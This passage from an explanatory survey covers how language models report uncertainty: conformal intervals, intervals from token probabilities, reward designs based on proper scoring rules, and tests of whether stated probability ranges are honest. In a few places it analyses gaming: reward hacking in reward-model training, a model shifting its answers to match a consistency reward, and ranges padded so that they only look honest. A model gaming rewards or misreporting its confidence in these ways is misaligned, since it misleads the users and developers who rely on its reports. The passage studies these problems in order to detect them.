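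A developer can correct intervals that are too narrow without changing the model. The usual method, conformal prediction, measures how far the model's intervals miss the true answers on questions where those answers are known, then widens later intervals to match.

1. For each question, the developer measures how far the truth falls outside the model's interval. If the truth is inside, the distance to the nearer end counts as a negative number.
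2. Sorted from lowest to highest, the nine results are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The model's own intervals contained the truth five times out of nine.
3. The developer multiplies 80% by the number of questions plus one, which gives 8, and takes the eighth result, 3.
4. The developer moves both ends of every new interval outwards by 3, so "10⁴ to 10⁶" becomes "10¹ to 10⁹".

If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the widened interval contains the truth.

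Epstein and colleagues applied this to FermiEval and brought all three main models close to the requested coverage. The average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. But the method can make intervals very wide. With 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, it widens every interval at both ends by the fifth-largest miss, even for questions that are easy for the model.

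Hobor and colleagues adjust intervals by multiplying their widths instead of adding a fixed amount. They use the calibration questions to compare each error with the width of the model's interval, and set the multiplier from those comparisons. The new interval extends from the estimate by the original width times the multiplier in each direction. With a multiplier of 2, an estimate of 30% with an interval from 25% to 35% gets a new interval from 10% to 50%. Wider intervals grow by more, so the adjustment preserves any information the widths held about difficulty. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset.

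Narrower intervals need more widening to reach the same coverage. If errors follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 44% to 95% requires intervals about 3.4 times as wide, and raising it from 9% to 95% requires them to be about 17 times as wide. Even with excellent coverage, a conformal interval can be too wide to be of much use. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a study that predicts gaps between groups, conformal intervals contained 98 of 100 true values but were too wide to show whether a gap was close to zero.

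### Accurate without being honest

The conformal guarantee holds for any intervals, however the model produced them. Suppose a model answered "10⁵ to 10⁵" to every FermiEval question. Calibration would measure how far the true answers usually lie from 10⁵ and widen the interval by that amount, which would give the right coverage. An honest model would need less widening, so its final intervals would be narrower. But good coverage after calibration doesn't show whether the model reported what it believed. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper arguing for a different kind of model, describes this sort of calibration as "imposed from outside".

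The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. In *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), constant-width intervals for university intake with a 90% target had 83.3% coverage overall, but 92.0% in one fifth of the cases and 65.8% in another fifth. A user with a question from the second group would have expected a 10% chance of a miss, when the actual rate was 34.2%.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when conditions change. In the same study, a more refined conformal method had 89.3% coverage in 2024, the year of its calibration data, but 74.6% in 2025, after a regulatory reform. The average error rose from 11.3 to 18.5, while the intervals became narrower. A language model's users choose their own questions, so a developer can't assume the questions will resemble the calibration set.

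### Intervals from token probabilities

Another method builds the interval from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, instead of asking the model to write one. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a single power of ten and recorded the 20 most likely first tokens with their probabilities. They added up the probabilities, starting with the most likely answer, until the total passed the requested level.

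Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40% to 10¹², 30% to 10¹³, 15% to 10¹¹, 10% to 10¹⁴ and 5% to 10⁶. The first four add up to 95%, so the 90% interval runs from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴. A 99% interval must also include 10⁶, so it runs from 10⁶ to 10¹⁴.

On the test questions, coverage at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels was 85%, 89% and 90%, much closer to the targets than that of the intervals the model wrote. The next table compares the three methods' interval scores, measured in powers of ten, where lower is better.

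| Level requested | Written by the model | Conformal | From token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

At the 90% level, the token-probability intervals had better coverage than the written ones but a worse score, so they achieved that coverage inefficiently. The method does not guarantee coverage, and it works only with models whose providers reveal enough of the token probabilities.

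The results still bear on honesty, because if GPT-4o-mini's probabilities are spread over several powers of ten, a narrow written interval does not match how the model would answer the question directly. Epstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words contributes to the mismatch. After a model has written out one line of reasoning, the answers that fit it are less varied than those it might have given before. But they also rescaled the probabilities using questions with known answers, which may account for part of the improvement.

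### Training on a set of answers

The repairs described so far leave the model unchanged, but training could reward a model for having the right amount of uncertainty. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained Qwen3-4B this way to predict the running time or memory use of code and three chemical properties of molecules. They had the model predict each number 12 times and scored the predictions together, as a sample from its distribution. RLCR, the method that rewards a right answer and an honest confidence figure, scores one response at a time.

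Park and colleagues base their reward on the continuous ranked probability score, which is strictly proper for whole distributions. The reward for a set of predictions is half the average distance between the predictions, minus their average distance from the truth. Each prediction's own reward is the reward for the full set minus the reward for the set without it. The table shows the rewards in their example, which has three predictions and a true value of 5.

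| Prediction | Reward from squared error | Reward for improving the set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

The prediction of 8 is furthest from the truth, but it earns the same reward as the prediction of 4 because it is the only one on the high side. With a squared-error reward, the model does best by always giving the mean of its distribution, so its answers bunch together and no longer show any uncertainty.

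After training with the new reward, the share of true values that fell inside 90% intervals built from the predictions differed from 90% by 3 percentage points, averaged over five datasets. The difference was 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 42 points after training with squared error. The new reward also improved accuracy. On running times, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.66 with the new reward and 0.61 with ordinary fine-tuning.

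Park and colleagues made a further adjustment to the spread of all three methods' predictions before calculating those coverage figures. The raw predictions were probably still too close together. On the running-time data, the share of cases with predictions on both sides of the truth rose from 37.7% to 53.6%, but 12 independent draws from a calibrated distribution would fall on both sides about 85% of the time (11 times in 13). The reward itself slightly biases predictions toward being too close together, because with 12 predictions the term for spread has only eleven twelfths of its proper weight.

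This training affects how much a model's answers vary, but the model never writes an interval. To get one, a user would have to ask the same question many times and calculate it from the answers. Park and colleagues also used the quantile loss to train separate prediction heads, small networks that output numbers directly. These were less accurate than the model trained with the new reward, with a correlation of 0.58 on running times. That comparison does not show whether their quantiles had the right coverage.

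### Training reward models on quantiles

Quantile training has a more direct use in reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response. Developers use these predictions as rewards when training another model. A single predicted rating doesn't show how reliable it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gave 8 to a helpful response and a mistaken 20 to a wordy one. Training would have discouraged the helpful response because its score was below the group's average of 9.

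Pan and colleagues train the reward model with the quantile loss to predict several evenly spaced quantiles of the rating, and use the median as the reward. The quantiles divide the scale into slices with equal predicted probability. The interval is the shortest run of neighbouring slices, and a conformal step sets how many slices it contains. For wide classes of beliefs, no score can directly reward a model for reporting the shortest interval. This method avoids the problem by rewarding the individual quantiles and choosing the shortest run afterwards.

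The quantile loss does not discourage absurdly extreme values at the outermost quantiles, 0% and 100%. At 0%, it penalizes only a report above the true rating, so any sufficiently low number has a loss of zero. Likewise, any sufficiently high number has a loss of zero at 100%. An interval that includes an outermost slice could therefore be much too wide.

Pan and colleagues prove that the conformal step guarantees coverage on average. They also prove that coverage approaches the target for nearly every individual response as the calibration data grow, but only if the learned quantiles approach the true ones and the ratings have a single peak. During training, their method gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. They report better calibration on three preference datasets and less reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

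Quantile training compares predictions with numerical ratings, but many reward models learn only from choices between two responses, which provide no ratings. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for such models. These methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between copies of the model, or from an approximate Bayesian calculation, and multiply it by a factor that the developer chooses. Because this factor determines the interval's width, training does not reward any particular coverage.

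### An experiment still to run

No published study appears to have used the interval score to train a language model to write intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko propose this as future work, with their logarithmic version of the score as the reward. The closest example is the model for analysing tables, whose reward includes a term based on the interval score. According to *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, its 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time on 7 of 13 test datasets, and some were slightly too narrow.

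Training a language model this way could run into the problem that Bereket and Leskovec found with stated confidence. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the developer asks for a 90% interval, and the model gives two answers, "5 to 95" and "10 to 90". The honest answer, "5 to 95", has the better expected loss, 95 against 100. But the narrower one has the lower loss about 81% of the time, because its misses are rare but heavily penalized. If the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the two rewards, each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, so the narrower interval averages +0.62. With two answers per question, training would keep rewarding small reductions in width until the interval contained the truth only about half the time.

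Leaving out that division removes the bias. As with stated confidence, a model that almost always gives narrow intervals may need examples of wider ones first. The developer could also vary the requested confidence level from question to question and adjust the penalty to match. A model that gave the same interval at 90% and 99%, as GPT-4o-mini nearly did, would then lose reward at one level or both.

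## When a language model gives a range of probabilities, is it honest?

A single right or wrong answer can't show whether "40% to 70% likely" was an honest range, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of honesty, such as whether the range narrows when the model has more evidence.

### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) give a model the possible answers to a question and prompt it for a lower and an upper probability for each. The lower probability is "the smallest probability you consider plausible that the answer is correct", and the upper probability is the largest "defensible" one. If the question has no answer options, the model first lists possible answers.

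A program then adds up the lower probabilities and repeats the request if the total exceeds 100%. This check would reject the election forecast that gave each of three candidates at least a 55% chance of winning.

The width of the range for one answer is the upper probability minus the lower one. Yang and colleagues calculate the width for a whole question by adding up the lower probabilities of all the answers and subtracting the total from 100%. The honest lower probabilities for heads and tails are both 50% for the tested coin, which gives a width of zero, and both 0% for the unseen coin, which gives a width of 100%.

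This shortcut gives an upper limit on the intended measure, which is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any combination of answers. Finding that gap exactly requires checking every combination, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten answers.

A model's ranges can pass the check and still contradict each other. For example, a model might give "50% to 90%" for heads and the same for tails. If tails has at least a 50% chance, heads can't have a 90% chance. The lower probabilities add up to 100%, so the width for the whole question is zero, although each range is 40 points wide. A stricter check would compare each upper probability with 100% minus the sum of the other answers' lower probabilities.

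### Noise and ignorance in a letter puzzle

Yang and colleagues tested whether the ranges separate ignorance from chance by giving GPT-5-mini words that a hidden rule had changed. The rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. The researchers also put random letters in lower case, so RNCCY might appear as RnCCy, but ignored capitals when marking the model's answers. More examples help a model work out the rule, but they can't help it predict which letters will be in lower case.

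In the first experiment, the model always saw 80 examples. As the chance that a letter was in lower case rose from 0% to 50%, the width of the model's ranges stayed about the same. When the researchers asked for a single confidence figure instead, the model's confidence fell roughly in line with the increase in that chance.

The second experiment kept the chance of lower case at 25% and varied the number of examples up to 80. The ranges narrowed as the model made fewer mistakes, while the uncertainty in its single-number estimates stayed high. Each setting had 25 runs, five on each of five sets of examples.

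The single figures may also have been honest reports. If a model takes "correct" to mean that the capitals must also match, it can't be sure of its answer even if it knows the rule. For a four-letter word, the most likely result is all capitals, which has a chance of 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A model that knows the rule should give a narrow range around 32%, and one that doesn't should give a wide range. The widths of the ranges in this experiment showed that difference, which a single figure can't express.

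This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one artificial task. The model might also be narrowing its range based on the number of examples in the prompt, regardless of what they reveal, because people usually sound surer when they have more evidence. Repeating the same example 80 times would help settle this, because an honest range should then stay wide.

The absolute widths of the ranges also seem to mean little. In another version, the researchers asked for a single probability several times and used the lowest and highest answers as the range. This range narrowed as the model saw more examples, but only from a width of about 0.65 to 0.5.

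### Ranges on ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of several datasets, repeating each test five times. The table shows how well two measures distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions with only one right answer. As before, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | GPT-5, single confidence | GPT-5, width of range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, width of range |
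|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA (open questions) | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA (open questions) | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the two measures differ by less than the usual variation between repeats. For Gemini, the width does better by four or five points.

Even Gemini's result doesn't show that the width of a range adds information beyond a single confidence figure. If a model always gave 100% as the upper probability for its chosen answer, the width would be 100% minus the lower probability, so the lower probability alone would give the same information. The letter puzzle is better evidence because the width and the single confidence figure behaved differently there.

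Discrimination also depends only on how the widths rank the answers, so halving the width of every range would not change the scores. Yang and colleagues do not report whether answers with a range of "40% to 70%" were right between 40% and 70% of the time.

Some questions have more than one right answer. For example, England and Wales hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup together, so a model asked which country hosted it could fairly name either. To detect such questions, the researchers used prices instead of ranges. They asked how much the model would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a given answer is right, with the prices for all the answers adding up to exactly $1. Evenly spread prices were a better sign of ambiguity than the model's own estimate of how likely the question was to be ambiguous.

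The ranges are also a problem when a question is ambiguous. If England and Wales are both right, an honest model might give each a range whose lower end is near 100%, but the prompt doesn't allow the lower ends to add up to more than 100%. The numbers make sense only if "correct" means matching a single answer on a marking sheet, and the prompt for ranges doesn't include that definition.

### Do the ranges explain the model's choice of answer?

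If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the worst expected reward for an answer is its lower probability, so a model that follows the worst-case rule will choose the answer with the highest lower probability. Suppose it gives answer A 40% to 60% and answer B 30% to 80%. It will choose A, even though B has the higher midpoint and the higher upper probability.

On AmbigQA, the worst-case rule matched the model's actual choice more often than three alternatives did: choosing the highest upper probability, choosing the highest single probability, and averaging the model's probabilities over different interpretations of the question.

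The match suggests that the ranges are related to what the model does. But the model chose its answer first and assessed the options afterwards, so it may have put a high lower bound on the probability of whichever option it had already picked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify their assumption that the model's reports are roughly rational.

The experiments also didn't train any model on its ranges or reward it for them, so they show that a prompted range can be informative, but not that a reward would keep it honest. Training for average reward would favour a single number or a range whose width is unrelated to the evidence.

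### Ranges put into words

People often express a range of probabilities with a word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. But this range comes from the vagueness of the word, not from a lack of evidence. Someone could say "heads is likely" about a coin that has landed heads in 700 of 1,000 tosses, or on a hunch about a coin nobody has tossed.

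*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability, including "possible" and "unlikely", into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people did, so a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the number the model gives that word.

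The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate request what number that word means. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points away from the original number on average. Llama 3 8B's were off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

A model can interpret a word as people do and still use it differently when describing its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the phrases that GPT-4o wrote when answering science questions. They gave the phrases values between 0 and 1, chosen to best predict which answers were right. The table compares some of these values with people's average readings of the phrases.

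| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The zero for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer containing the word was wrong, because the fitted values are not frequencies and a few wrong answers can push the value of a rare phrase to an extreme. Still, "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely", which readers would not expect. Petridis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and its average error in turning numbers into words and back was only 7 points. The model seems to have more trouble judging its own answers or choosing words for them than understanding the words.

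The number a model attaches to a word can also depend on things that should not matter. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that models interpret the same phrase differently depending on whether the statement it describes is true. People do this too, but much less. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made a model's estimates more rigid, and that switching from English to Chinese often shifted them. The underlying study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), tested models such as GPT-4, so newer ones may behave differently.

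### Rewarding confidence that matches the model's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) tried a reward with a different standard of honesty. The main part of the reward compares a model's stated confidence with how consistently the model gives the same answer, rather than with whether the answer is right.

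1. The model answers a question several times and writes a confidence figure after each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate how consistently the model makes each claim across its attempts.
3. The reward is higher when the confidence figures are close to these estimates. Other parts of the reward depend on accuracy, on whether confidence matches accuracy, and on the format.
4. The model also predicts what share of its figures will match. When a response matches better than average, an accurate prediction makes the training reinforce it more strongly.
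5. After training, a second model rewrites the answers, replacing the figures with suitable words such as "probably".

Suppose three of a response's four figures match, a better-than-average share of 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, the consistency part of the training signal doubles. If it predicted 0.25, the error is 0.5, and the consistency part is multiplied by 2 − 0.5² = 1.75.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets. They scored how closely stated confidence matched consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

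| Model | Before training | Trained without the prediction step | Trained with it | After rewriting in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

With special prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The full training also raised accuracy, from 55% to 57% for Qwen and from 31% to 41% for Llama. Without the prediction step, Qwen scored 0.75 on the kind of trivia it had trained on but did badly on most other subjects.

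A reward of this kind can detect when a model attaches "almost certainly" to an answer it gives on only half of its attempts. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, it can't detect when a model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. Liu and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for checking the facts. The parts of their reward that depend on right answers reduce this problem but don't remove it.

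How consistently a model gives an answer can also differ from how likely it thinks the answer is. A model that gives a coin a 55% chance of landing heads may guess "heads" every time, because heads is more likely. The main part of the reward is then highest when the model states 100% confidence. A model can also bring its consistency closer to its stated confidence by changing its answers. If it claims 90% confidence in an answer that it gives 60% of the time, it can start giving that answer more often.

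The impossibility theorems don't cover this reward, because it depends on the model's other answers as well as on the report and the outcome. A developer could extend it to ranges by asking for a range on one attempt and a single probability on another, then using the interval score to score the range against that probability, as with forecasts of a model's later estimate. But a model might say 50% on every attempt for both the tested coin and the unseen one. The highest-scoring range would then be "50% to 50%" for both, because this reward measures how stable the model's estimate is, not how much evidence supports it.

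### Telling an honest range from a formality

A model could answer any request for a range by taking its best guess and adding ten points on each side. The table lists tests that could distinguish such a range from an honest one.

| Test | What researchers have tried | What they have not tried |
|---|---|---|
| Does the range narrow with more evidence? | The letter puzzle | Repeated or irrelevant evidence; factual questions with documents added one by one |
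| Is it narrower for a known chance than for ignorance? | The letter puzzle, with random lower-case letters | A direct comparison such as the tested and unseen coins |
| Does it fit the model's repeated answers? | The same test for single confidence figures | A comparison of stated ranges with how much the model's estimates vary |
| Does it fit the bets the model accepts? | A comparison with the model's choice of answer | Actual offers to buy and sell at different prices |
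| Does it survive rewording? | Changes of language and gender, for probability words | The same changes for numerical ranges |
| Does it survive changed incentives? | None of these studies tried this | Telling the model that wide ranges are unwelcome; training it with a reward |

For the betting test, researchers could offer to buy and sell tickets at different prices, each paying $1 if an event happens. If a model gives rain a range of "40% to 70%" but buys a ticket on rain at 54 cents and sells one at 56, it is acting on a single probability of about 55%. The ticket prices that Yang and colleagues asked for can't show this, because they had to add up to $1. Someone with a range of "0% to 100%" for an unseen coin would pay nothing for a ticket on either heads or tails, so their prices would add up to $0.

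A refusal to bet could also come from general caution. To check for this, researchers would need to offer the same tickets on a coin with a known 50% chance of heads. A model that buys at 45 cents on the known coin but refuses on the unseen one is treating the two differently, which is consistent with the ranges it reported. Many textbooks discuss examples like these, so a model may have learned the expected answers, and new examples would make a better test.

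It is easy to test whether rewording a question changes a model's range. A model that says rain is 40% to 70% likely should, when asked separately, say that a dry day is 30% to 60% likely. It should also give about the same range in French or as odds. Models may fail these tests, since the wording of the prompt affected GPT-5.4's intervals for quantities. Petridis and colleagues used one fixed wording for their instructions and acknowledge that another might have given different numbers.

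Changed incentives matter most for training. Ulmer and colleagues describe research showing that people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status or when the consequences are serious. A model might likewise narrow its range for a user who says that vague answers are annoying, but an honest range should stay the same if the evidence hasn't changed.

A stronger version of this test would measure a model's ranges for known and unknown chances, train the model with a proposed reward, and measure its ranges again on new examples. If the reward works, the ranges should still be wide where evidence is thin and narrow where the chance is well known. If the ranges end up equally wide in both cases, training has stopped them from showing how well the chance is known, even if the model's answers have become more accurate.
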